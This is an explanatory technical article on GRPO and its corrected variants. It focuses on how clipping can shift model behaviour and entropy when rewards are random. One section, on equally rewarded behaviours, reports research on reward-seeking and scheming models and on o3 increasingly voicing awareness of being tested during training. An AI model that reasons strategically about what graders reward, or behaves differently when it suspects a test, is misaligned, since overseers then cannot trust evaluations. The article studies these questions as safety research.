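# Corrected Variants of GRPO and Reward-Independent Drift: Dr. GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, Asymmetric Clipping and Dynamic Sampling

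## What is reward-independent drift, and where in GRPO could it arise?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The model answers each prompt many times, a scoring rule grades the answers, and an update makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from DeepSeek on a mathematics model, introduced the algorithm. GRPO is now a standard choice for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker scores each response, for instance by comparing its final number with the known solution.

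Reward-independent drift is a systematic change in how often the model shows some behaviour when the reward carries no information about that behaviour. Interest in it grew after *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, gained 21.4 percentage points on a benchmark after training on randomly assigned rewards. The paper proposed that one part of GRPO's update rule amplifies high-prior behaviours, which are those the model already shows often before this training. This explanation is still disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards in RLVR, lists two alternatives: benchmark problems that had leaked into the model's earlier training data, and the strength of the model itself.

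Several corrected versions of GRPO are now in use. Dr. GRPO drops two divisions from the formula, DAPO loosens a limit on updates and discards uninformative prompts, and GSPO applies the limit to whole responses instead of single tokens. Each removes some bias, but whether any of them removes the drift depends on where in the algorithm the drift arises.

### One GRPO step

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As a policy, it is a probability distribution over the next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. A response sampled during training is called a rollout.

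Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The basic tool is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response sampled from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $r$ its reward. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, called the score, points in the direction that makes $y$ more probable, and the reward scales the update in that direction. A raw estimate of this average is very noisy, so algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward, roughly the reward the model was expected to earn on that prompt. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt,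 including $y$ itself. This saves memory, but as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, it needs many more samples per prompt, because each response is evaluated only relative to the others in its group.

A step begins with sampling. The training program stores the current policy as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, draws a batch of prompts, and samples a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1,\dots,o_G$ for each prompt. DeepSeek used $G=64$; much smaller groups are common in research. The checker then gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the program converts rewards into advantages:

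$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1, −1. If only one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.73, and the three wrong ones get about −0.58 each. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so GRPO cannot credit one reasoning step over another. If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

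Next come the updates. Generating text is expensive, so many training recipes use one batch of rollouts for several gradient steps, often by cutting it into minibatches. After the first of these steps the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. The importance ratio tracks the difference, token by token:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})}$$

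An update is on-policy when the rollouts come from exactly the current policy, so that every ratio is 1. With these pieces in place, the full quantity that GRPO maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big\{\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big\}-\beta\,D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

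The expectation is over prompts and groups of responses sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The outer sum averages over the group, and the inner sum averages over the $|o_i|$ tokens of each response, so every response has the same total weight regardless of length. The original version uses a single clipping threshold, $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}=\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, commonly 0.2.

The clip function keeps the ratio between the two thresholds, and the minimum determines when the clipped value is used. Suppose a token had probability 0.40 at sampling and has 0.50 now, a ratio of 1.25. If its rollout has a positive advantage, its gradient vanishes because the ratio is already above the upper limit of 1.2. This is upper clipping. In lower clipping, the gradient vanishes because the advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below 0.8. A token at 1.25 with a negative advantage keeps its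 gradient, so the update can still lower its probability. Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio further past its limit, but it sets no hard bound on how far the parameters move. It also has no effect when every ratio is 1, which was the case by design in DeepSeek's original run because it made only one update per batch of rollouts.

The last term, $D_{i,t}$, estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. DeepSeek weighted it with $\beta=0.04$. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set $\beta$ to zero, reasoning that a learned reward model becomes unreliable far from its training data while a rule-based checker does not. If the term is kept, it also acts on the policy regardless of reward, though its purpose is to hold the policy near the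 reference model.

One more quantity comes up constantly in work on drift. Policy entropy,

$$\mathcal H=-\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

measures how spread out the policy is. Two equally likely responses give an entropy of 0.69, a 90/10 split gives 0.33, and a model that always writes the same thing has an entropy of zero. A low value means that the output is predictable, which is no guarantee that it is correct.

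### Drift, learning and chance

Let $p_\theta(b)$ be the share of rollouts that show behaviour $b$, averaged over the training prompts. If the reward is independent of $b$, the reward-independent drift of $b$ is the average change in $p_\theta(b)$ from the start to the end of training, taken over many runs that start from the same model and differ only in their random seeds.

A separate kind of drift is a change in the relative frequency of two behaviours that earn the same reward while other behaviours earn less. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 60% of rollouts, by enumerating cases in 20%, and gets it wrong in the remaining 20%, and training then eliminates the wrong answers. If algebra ends at 75% and enumeration at 25%, both have grown but their ratio is still three to one, so there has been no drift between them. If they end at 95% and 5%, there has been a lot of drift,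 even though the checker rewarded both equally.

An algorithm can be free of one kind of drift and prone to the other. When rewards are pure noise, no behaviour earns less than the rest on average. But when wrong answers earn less, the update shifts probability from them to the two correct methods, and the update rule, rather than the reward, determines how those methods share it.

Both kinds differ from ordinary learning, in which a common behaviour grows because it earns more reward. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong forum post about how scheming or reward-seeking reasoning might emerge, takes as its simplest hypothesis that patterns of thought correlated with high reward become more common during training. The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math models write Python-like code, without running it, in about 65% of their solutions, and this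 habit correlates with better results. Ordinary learning therefore predicts that code-writing will grow under a correct reward, but the same growth under coin-flip rewards would need another explanation.

Chance is the other confounder. Sampled updates are noisy, and a single run will wander even if the algorithm has no preferred direction. Suppose a behaviour starts at 80%, and that training on noise pushes it to 100% in four runs out of five and to zero in the fifth. The average is still 80%, so there is no drift in the sense defined above, yet most people who tried it once would report that the common behaviour had won. Entropy falls to zero in all five runs, which makes falling entropy poor evidence of drift on its own. (Population geneticists use the word the other way round: their "drift" is the chance part.)

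The distinction between equally rewarded behaviours bears most directly on AI safety. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Similarly, a language model might reach a correct answer by working honestly on the user's problem or by reasoning strategically about what the grader will reward, and both answers earn a reward of 1. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that reward-seekers, schemers (which seek influence for some later purpose) and models with mixtures of narrower motives can all earn the maximum reward. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which of these emerges then depends on "implicit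 priors". Drift could be one way a prior determines the outcome, by entrenching whichever way of reasoning was more common at the start and eliminating the rarer one, which could be good or bad for safety. There is evidence that the frequency of strategic reasoning about grading changes during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that during a stretch of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such reasoning more broadly accompanied both aligned and misaligned actions. They suspect that it helps to earn reward, which would make the rise ordinary learning, but their data do not settle whether drift contributed.

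### The random-reward test

The random-reward test is one way to isolate the algorithm's own contribution. It replaces the checker with an independent coin flip, so each rollout gets a reward of 1 or 0 regardless of its content. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so the true policy gradient is exactly zero. An algorithm that follows the true gradient should give a flat curve when averaged over seeds, and any systematic movement must come from the algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues proposed the test as a diagnostic for reinforcement learning algorithms. Its smallest version replaces the language model with a choice between two actions that have the same average reward. In the later conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues also recommend uninformative rewards as a routine control.

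Oertell and colleagues trained language models with GRPO and saw accuracy rise on one seed and fall on another. They blame clipping and normalisation, since accuracy held steady under two algorithms without these features. That explanation is reasonable, but two seeds moving in opposite directions do not show whether GRPO tends to raise or lower accuracy, so averaging over seeds is essential.

The coin that sets the reward must also be blind, meaning that its outcome does not depend on the response's text or correctness. This rules out rewarding wrong answers, which still uses the answer checker, and rewarding a particular format, which requires inspecting the text. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with blind coins, swapping the answer checker for any other leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged, so no information about correctness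 can enter through the reward. Training can still push the model in a particular direction, because an update rule can favor one without any labels.

The smallest GRPO group has two rollouts. Suppose one solves the problem in code, the other uses prose, and a fair coin flip sets each reward to 0 or 1. The four outcomes are equally likely. If both rollouts earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. If only the code earns 1, the advantages are +1 for code and −1 for prose, and an on-policy update makes code more likely and prose less likely. If only the prose earns 1, the update is the same size in the opposite direction. The average update is therefore zero, so this group produces no drift, whichever style the model prefers.

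The general argument takes three steps. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, because the formula subtracts the mean. They are also exchangeable: the coins ignore the text, so relabelling the rollouts leaves the joint distribution of the advantages as it was, and all $G$ of them must have the same expected value. Equal numbers that sum to zero are each zero, so $\mathbb{E}[A_i]=0$. Dividing by the standard deviation does not disturb this, since it divides the whole group by one number that does not depend on the order of the rollouts. Finally, hold the text of the rollouts fixed. Each score vector $S_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)$ is then a constant, and the expected update is

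$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_iS_i\;\Big|\;o_1,\dots,o_G\right]=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbb{E}[A_i]\,S_i=0.$$

An unclipped on-policy update therefore has no systematic direction. Dividing by response length does not change this, because the length is fixed once the text is, so the division only rescales a quantity whose mean is zero. Mao and colleagues show the same for a version that averages over all the tokens in a group. The argument also holds for a biased coin. If each response has a one-in-four chance of being rewarded, a group of four most often has one rewarded response with an advantage of +1.73 and three unrewarded responses at −0.58, which is asymmetric but still averages zero. If the coin is fair, each advantage is also distributed symmetrically around zero, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploration vs Exploitation*.

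A behaviour that appears in most of the group's rollouts receives most of both the reinforcement and the punishment. If six of eight rollouts use code and a coin flip decides each reward, then on average three of the six are rewarded and three are not.

By this argument, only noise remains in the update. Mao and colleagues calculate its variance for a single prompt. When rewards are fair coin flips, the variance is about 1.76 times larger in groups of four responses than in groups of eight, other things equal. The noise is also spread unevenly over the possible changes to the model, because the prompts and the current policy determine which responses appear, and therefore which parameters the noise affects.

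The result is also limited because it concerns the average gradient, while drift concerns behaviour, and the relation between the two is nonlinear. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds, governs how often a model writes code, and the current rate is 80%. A step of +0.5 raises the rate to 86.8%, and a step of −0.5 lowers it to 70.8%. The two steps average to zero, but the average rate is now 78.8%, a small shift *against* the common behaviour. Mao and colleagues give the general form of this effect, which grows with the square of the step size and can have either sign. Chen and colleagues find a similar limit with entropy. In a standard first-order formula, the change in entropy is proportional to minus the covariance between a response's log-probability and its advantage. Under random rewards that covariance is zero, yet entropy changed in their experiments, which they attribute to the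 higher-order terms and the clipping that the formula omits. AdamW, the usual optimiser, also rescales each gradient using the history of earlier ones, so a gradient with mean zero need not produce a step with mean zero.

### Where a bias could enter

That leaves five suspects in the objective and the data it consumes.

- Division by response length gives each token of a short correct answer a larger push than each token of a long one, and penalises long wrong answers more lightly.
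- Division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail.
- Clipping drops some gradients and keeps others, depending on the sign of the advantage and on how far the token's probability has moved.
- The choice of prompts determines which behaviours the model gets to sample, and which groups fall silent.
- The sampling of behaviour itself fills each group with whatever the model already does most.

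Liu and colleagues correctly identified both divisions as biases when the rewards are real. Two correct solutions of 200 and 400 tokens to the same problem have the same advantage, but each token of the shorter one gets twice the weight. This could well shift the balance between equally rewarded behaviours. In an on-policy run on random rewards, however, both divisions only rescale contributions that cancel on average, so to first order neither can produce reward-independent drift.

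Sampling is a harder case. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) argues that similar rollouts in a group yield highly correlated gradients, which overweight frequent reasoning patterns and bias the policy towards them. Under random rewards, these gradients are as likely to lower the probability of a frequent pattern as to raise it, so they add noise but no consistent direction. The argument is stronger when the reward is informative, because then the gradients need not cancel out. Similarly, the choice of prompts affects the noise under random rewards and can affect the direction of the updates under real ones.

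Clipping, however, treats positive and negative advantages differently once the ratios have left 1, so their contributions to the average update no longer have to cancel. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves that if each update used the exact average over all possible samples, with small enough steps, clipping would leave a policy unchanged wherever the plain update does. Under random rewards, the plain average update is zero everywhere, so any bias from clipping must come from the noise of finite batches.

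## How can clipping move a model when the reward carries no information?

Clipping can act only from the second minibatch after sampling, once the first update has changed the policy. When rewards are random, that update favours some tokens over others by chance. Later minibatches therefore contain tokens whose ratios are already above or below 1, for reasons unrelated to their own rewards.

In the random-reward runs of Shao and colleagues, each sampling phase produced 1,024 rollouts, 16 for each of 64 prompts. The training program split them into eight minibatches of 128 and made one update on each, using every rollout once. Clipping could occur in every update except the first.

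### How clipping unbalances the average

Suppose a token in a later minibatch has, by chance, risen to 1.25 times its probability at sampling. Its own rollout has not yet been used in training, so its ratio is independent of its random reward. Let $g$ be the gradient of the ratio, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the token's probability. If the advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the token contributes $+g$ or $-g$ to the update without clipping, and the average is zero. With a clipping threshold of 0.2, the positive case contributes nothing because the ratio already exceeds 1.2, but the negative case still contributes $-g$, so the average is $-g/2$. When the ratio is below 0.8, only the negative case is clipped, and the average is $+g/2$.

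| Ratio of the token | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | $+g$ | 0 | $+g/2$ |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | $+g$ | $-g$ | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | $-g$ | $-g/2$ |

In an appendix, Shao and colleagues derive this for any distribution of advantages with mean zero. Let $\mu=P(A>0)\,\mathbb{E}[A\mid A>0]$ be what the positive advantages contribute to the mean. The negative ones must then contribute $-\mu$. Inside the limits the two cancel. Outside them one is missing, and the expected gradient of the whole objective reduces to

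$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta J]=\mu\;\mathbb{E}\big[s(\rho)\,\nabla_\theta\rho\big],\qquad s(\rho)=\begin{cases}+1 & \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ \phantom{+}0 & 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon\\ -1 & \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

The factor $\mu$ is half the average absolute advantage. For fair-coin rewards and groups of 16, Chen and colleagues report an average of 0.967, so $\mu$ is about 0.48 and the table above is nearly exact.

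The derivation depends on using each rollout once. The factor $\mu$ can be taken outside the expectation only if a token's advantage is independent of its ratio. In a second pass over the same rollouts, the first pass would already have raised the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantages, so a token with a ratio above 1.2 would be more likely to have a positive advantage. Few negative samples would then remain above the limit to push the token down, so the formula would overstate the downward push. Even the unclipped gradient might not average to zero on a second pass. A milder version of the problem arises if a group's rollouts are split across minibatches, because their advantages sum to zero and each one gives some information about the others.

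### The sign criterion

Discarding gradients creates no bias if the rule for discarding them depends only on the ratio. Suppose a rule discarded every gradient whose ratio lay outside 0.8 to 1.2, whatever the advantage. At a ratio of 1.25, tokens with positive and negative advantages would both contribute nothing, so the average would stay at zero. More generally, if such a rule keeps a fraction $m(\rho)$ of each gradient, the expected contribution of a token is $m(\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[A]\,\nabla_\theta\rho$, which is zero because $\mathbb{E}[A]=0$.

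Every method that modifies clipping can therefore be judged by whether its rule for discarding gradients depends on the advantage's sign. If the rule does not depend on the sign and each rollout is fresh, random rewards leave the expected update at zero, but a rule that does depend on it can make the expected update nonzero once some ratios have crossed a limit. The clipping in PPO and GRPO depends on the sign by design. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) explains that it acts only in the direction that the advantage pushes the ratio.

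A rule can also depend indirectly on the sign of the advantage. When a coin flip gives a reward only one time in four, positive advantages are usually larger in magnitude than negative ones, so a rule that discarded unusually large advantages would discard mostly positive ones.

A method that meets the criterion may still shift behaviour slightly, because the criterion concerns only the average gradient. When a method fails it, the direction of the drift depends on which tokens cross which clipping limit.

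### Why a pull toward old values can favour common tokens

According to the formula, clipping pushes a token's probability back toward its old value when it has moved too far in either direction. Shao and colleagues themselves note that this bias discourages the model from leaving the region between the limits. This appears to contradict their proposal that clipping amplifies high-prior behaviours, because pushing probabilities back toward their old values should not entrench any behaviour.

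The two are consistent because the limits are proportional to a token's old probability, and no probability can exceed 1. A token with old probability $p$ reaches the upper limit at $(1+\varepsilon)p$. If $p$ is greater than $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, that limit is above 1, so the token can never reach it and upper clipping never counteracts chance increases in its probability. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ the threshold is 0.833. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token at 0.85, whose upper limit would be 1.02.

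A token with an old probability of 0.01 reaches its upper clipping limit at 0.012, an increase of 0.2 percentage points. Beyond that limit, the token's own rewarded samples no longer push its probability up. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) stresses that clipping limits in general can be exceeded. Here, a single step may overshoot the limit, and updates to other tokens may also raise this token's probability past it.

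*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a structural flaw of ratio clipping, which penalises improbable tokens too much and probable ones too little. It proposes limiting the divergence between the old and new policies directly. *BandPO* (2026) keeps an interval for the ratio but lets its width depend on the token's probability. This changes which tokens cross a limit and how often. The result of the sign criterion doesn't change as long as the rule still discards tokens with positive advantages when the ratio is above the interval and tokens with negative advantages when it is below.

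Shao and colleagues argue, correctly, that a token with probability 0.85 receives a net upward push because it can hit the lower clipping limit but not the upper one. With small steps, however, it should rarely reach the lower limit of 0.68, because the combined probability of all other tokens would have to rise from 0.15 to 0.32 within one sampling phase. The common token probably gains more indirectly. The probabilities at each position sum to 1, so any probability that clipping takes from rare tokens goes to the others, mostly to the most probable one.

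Rare tokens also receive upward pushes, however, when they fall below their lower limit, but these need not cancel the downward pushes. Suppose a position has only two possible tokens, at 90% and 10%, and chance moves the rarer token's log-odds up or down by 0.35 with equal probability. Its probability becomes 13.6% or 7.3%, outside its limits either way, while the common token stays inside its own. In both cases, the expected push on the log-odds is back toward 10%, with strength $\mu\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the rarer token's current probability. This strength is $0.118\mu$ after the rise and $0.067\mu$ after the fall, so the downward push is about 1.7 times as strong. The rarer token also needs a slightly smaller move in log-odds to cross the upper limit (0.21) than the lower one (0.25), so moves between those sizes trigger clipping only when they go up.

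Clipping therefore reverses more of a rare token's chance gains than of its chance losses. At the next sampling phase, the program stores the current policy as the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the clipping limits move with it, so the small difference can accumulate across phases. The imbalance is weaker when the tokens are closer in probability. If two tokens have probabilities of 65% and 35%, the same calculation gives a downward push only 1.2 times as strong as the upward one.

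Shao and colleagues looked for this concentration by tracking the average probability that Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned to the tokens of its own rollouts during training with random rewards. The average rose with clipping on and stayed roughly level with clipping off. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they offered clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they present it as the explanation. A rising average fits the mechanism, but the average would also rise if chance alone drove the model toward near-deterministic output, so the comparison needs many seeds to be strong evidence.

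### What each limit does to entropy

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mathematically separates lower clipping, which it calls "clip-low", from upper clipping, which it calls "clip-high". It calculates how one small update changes the entropy of the next-token distribution in one fixed context, meaning a prompt and the text so far.

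Their central quantity measures how each token affects entropy:

$$Q(a)=\pi(a)\big(\log\pi(a)+\mathcal H\big)$$

A small increase in a token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, changes the entropy $\mathcal H$ by $-Q(a)$ per unit. $Q(a)$ is positive if the token's probability is above $e^{-\mathcal H}$ and negative if it is below. For example, when two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, and $Q$ is +0.198 for the common token and −0.198 for the rare one. Raising the common token's logit therefore lowers the entropy and makes the output more predictable, while raising the rare token's logit has the opposite effect.

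To first order in the learning rate $\eta$, the change in entropy then splits into three parts:

$$\Delta\mathcal H\approx\eta\,d\,\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb E[A]\,\mathbb E[Q]-\mathbb E[AQ]}_{\text{without clipping}}+\underbrace{p\,\mathbb E\big[A^-(\mathbb E[Q]-Q)\mid \text{low}\big]}_{\text{lower clipping}}-\underbrace{q\,\mathbb E\big[A^+(\mathbb E[Q]-Q)\mid \text{high}\big]}_{\text{upper clipping}}\Big)$$

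Here $d$ is how often rollouts visit the context. The letters $p$ and $q$ stand for the current probability of drawing a token below the lower limit and above the upper limit, and "low" and "high" restrict the averages to those tokens. $A^+$ is the advantage when it is positive and zero otherwise, and $A^-$ is the size of the advantage when it is negative and zero otherwise. If the advantage is random with mean zero, the part without clipping vanishes, and $A^+$ and $A^-$ both average to the same $\mu$ as before:

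$$\Delta\mathcal H\approx\mu\,\eta\,d\,\Big(p\,\big(\mathbb E[Q]-\mathbb E[Q\mid\text{low}]\big)-q\,\big(\mathbb E[Q]-\mathbb E[Q\mid\text{high}]\big)\Big)$$

The direction now depends on which tokens are outside the limits. If those tokens are all improbable, their $Q$ is negative. The overall average $\mathbb E[Q]$ is never negative, so both differences are positive, and lower clipping raises entropy while upper clipping lowers it. In the 90/10 example the difference is 0.158 + 0.198, or about 0.36. This agrees with the restoring push. Lower clipping raises the probability of rare tokens that have fallen, which spreads the distribution out, and upper clipping lowers the probability of rare tokens that have risen, which concentrates it.

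Upper clipping can raise entropy instead of lowering it when a common token crosses the limit. Suppose two tokens start at 60% and 40%, and the first rises by chance to 75%. Its ratio is now 1.25, so upper clipping pushes it back toward 60%, which raises entropy. The effect of upper clipping on entropy therefore depends on the shape of the distribution.

Park and colleagues assume that one token, the "head", holds nearly all the probability. They prove that the usual signs then hold after a single update on one sampled token, provided that this token was the head, which is very likely under their assumption. The proof shows that the head cannot be outside either limit, so only improbable tokens can be. The head cannot exceed the upper limit because one of their conditions is that the other tokens together hold at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 16.7% at $\varepsilon=0.2$. This leaves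 the head with at least 83.3%, the same threshold as before. For the lower limit, they show that one small step cannot reduce the head's probability enough to cross it.

Another, much stricter condition guarantees that every token other than the head has a negative $Q$, even if the remaining probability is spread over the entire vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 to 150,000 tokens, the head must hold at least about 98.6% of the probability. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the signs may well hold at positions where the head holds less. A similar theorem for natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts each step to its effect on the probabilities, gives the same signs under a slightly different condition.

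### How often one token holds most of the probability

Park and colleagues measured this while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table shows the share of positions where the most probable token had at least the stated probability.

| Training step | At least 0.7 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| 120 | 95% | 89% | 80% |
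| 240 | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| 360 | 97% | 92% | 86% |

At the 0.9 level, the share rose from 78% before training to 92% after 360 steps. The 0.99 level is the closer test of the theorem, and there the assumption fails at more than a third of positions at the start and about one in seven by the end. Among larger models, before any of this training, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reached the 0.99 level at 76% to 86% of positions, depending on the problem set, and Llama3-70B-Instruct at 50% to 70%.

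The positions that fail the test may matter most for drift between behaviours. Most tokens in a solution complete a word or copy a number, and the model is almost certain of them whichever method it is using. It has to choose between methods at a point where it is uncertain. If a model that writes code in 65% of its solutions made that choice at a single token, the probabilities there would be split 65/35, and the theorem would not cover that position. The two-token calculation suggests the imbalance still favours the common option there, but less strongly.

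As a counterexample, Park and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B network with random initial weights, whose output is close to uniform over the vocabulary. For an exactly uniform distribution, $Q$ is zero for every token, so the formula predicts no first-order effect from either limit. They had to narrow the limits to 0.02, because at 0.2 almost no token crossed them. Over 30 epochs of random rewards, the entropy varied by less than 0.00006, whether they used both limits or only one. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because a uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy, and small steps near a maximum hardly change the value, whatever causes them.

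### A matched test with a real optimiser

The theorems describe a simplified model in which every token in every context has its own parameter. A real transformer shares its parameters across contexts and usually trains with AdamW. Park and colleagues ran an intervention with Qwen2.5-3B to check whether the predicted signs hold in a real transformer.

They began from a saved checkpoint and a stored batch of rollouts, and made one AdamW update. Every ratio was 1 at that point, so clipping had no effect. They then made four copies of the complete training state, including the optimiser state, minibatch order and random seed. The second update used no clipping in one copy, only lower clipping in another, only upper clipping in a third, and both in the fourth. They measured the entropy of all four models on the same text, and repeated the experiment for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch,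 totalling about 397,000 tokens. Since the four copies differed only in the clipping rule, any difference in entropy must come from that rule.

| Limit switched on | Entropy change with the other limit off | Entropy change with the other limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower clipping | +0.00054 | +0.00064 |
| Upper clipping | −0.00157 | −0.00148 |

The signs match the theory in all four comparisons. Upper clipping had 2.3 to 2.9 times the effect of lower clipping, so using both limits lowered the entropy by about 0.0009 relative to no clipping. The same imbalance appeared in the random-reward runs, where entropy fell when both limits were 0.2. The imbalance is also in the same direction as in the two-token calculation, where a rare token is pushed down harder than up.

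This test is good evidence that the mechanism exists outside the simplified model, because its design removes the chance differences that make separate training runs hard to compare. But it covers only one update with active clipping, whereas the full runs made 16 updates per sampling phase. The advantages also came from a real answer checker instead of coin flips, so the test is relevant to ordinary training but does not isolate the random-reward case, in which the rest of the update averages to zero.

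### Where the theory stops

Park and colleagues list the first-order approximation and the simplified parameters as limitations. The sign theorem is narrower still, since it covers only a policy that is one single-sample update away from the policy that generated the rollouts. After several updates, a common token has had more chances to reach a clipping limit, and the proof no longer rules this out.

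The first-order approximation matters because entropy can change without any clipping. Chen and colleagues calculate the second-order term for an unclipped update under random rewards. With two possible actions, entropy falls on average if the more probable action has a probability below 82.4% and rises if it is above. Park and colleagues' formula omits both effects. Clipping's contribution is therefore best understood as the difference from the unclipped update, as in the matched test. The total entropy change in a run can be positive or negative.

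Chen and colleagues also doubt that the push from clipping is large enough to teach the model anything, though they agree that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. For those settings, they estimate that the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping.

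That estimate is weaker evidence against drift than it may seem, because it compares values of the objective, whereas training follows the gradient. The larger part is also noise under random rewards. Independent noise adds up in proportion to the square root of the number of updates, while a push in a constant direction adds up in proportion to the number itself. A push one-seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore catch up after about 290 (17²) updates.

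## What happened when models were trained on random rewards?

The debate over how far clipping moves a model in practice began with an experiment by Shao and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and varied only the rule that decided which rollouts earned a reward of 1. They set the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point, to zero. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The table shows the gains after 300 steps, each with one sampling phase and eight updates.

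| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | its final answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a fair coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts some answer in a LaTeX box | 13.8 |

Training on the random reward came within eight points of training on the true one. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems, the random reward raised accuracy by 10.2 points and the true reward by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose problems are newer than any of the models, rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

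Accuracy also rose when the coin was biased. Runs that rewarded 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of rollouts all ended 15 to 20 points higher, after a period in which accuracy fluctuated. A run that never gave a reward stayed where it was, as it must. The 0.1% run is hard to reconcile with clipping as the main cause. On average it rewarded one of the 1,024 rollouts in a sampling phase, which leaves about 98% of groups contributing no gradient. By the formula for $\mu$, the push from clipping should then be about 16 times weaker, relative to the noise, than with a fair coin. Yet the model reached a similar accuracy. This is a rough estimate about a single curve, but it suggests that chance caused some of the gain.

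### The rise of code

Under random rewards, the share of solutions containing Python code rose gradually from 65% to as much as 95.6%. A response counted as containing code if it included the word "python". Under the other false or weak rewards, the share reached about 90% within 15 steps. It also rose sharply at first under the true reward, but then fell back as the model became better at solving problems in prose. An informative reward could therefore reverse the shift toward the common behaviour, which a random reward had no information to do.

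This model solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. (Shao and colleagues also report the second figure as 35% and 29%, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) If accuracy with and without code had stayed fixed, increasing the share of answers with code from 65% to 95.6% would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points. The shift to code therefore explains roughly half of the 21.4-point gain. Some of the rest may come from less repetition, since a reward for avoiding repeated text also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

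That calculation assumes that the code style itself raises accuracy, and that the model doesn't just happen to use code on easier problems. Forcing every response to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, which supports the assumption. The same sentence lowered accuracy in most other models.

| Model | Solutions with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to use code (points) |
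|---|---|---|---|---|
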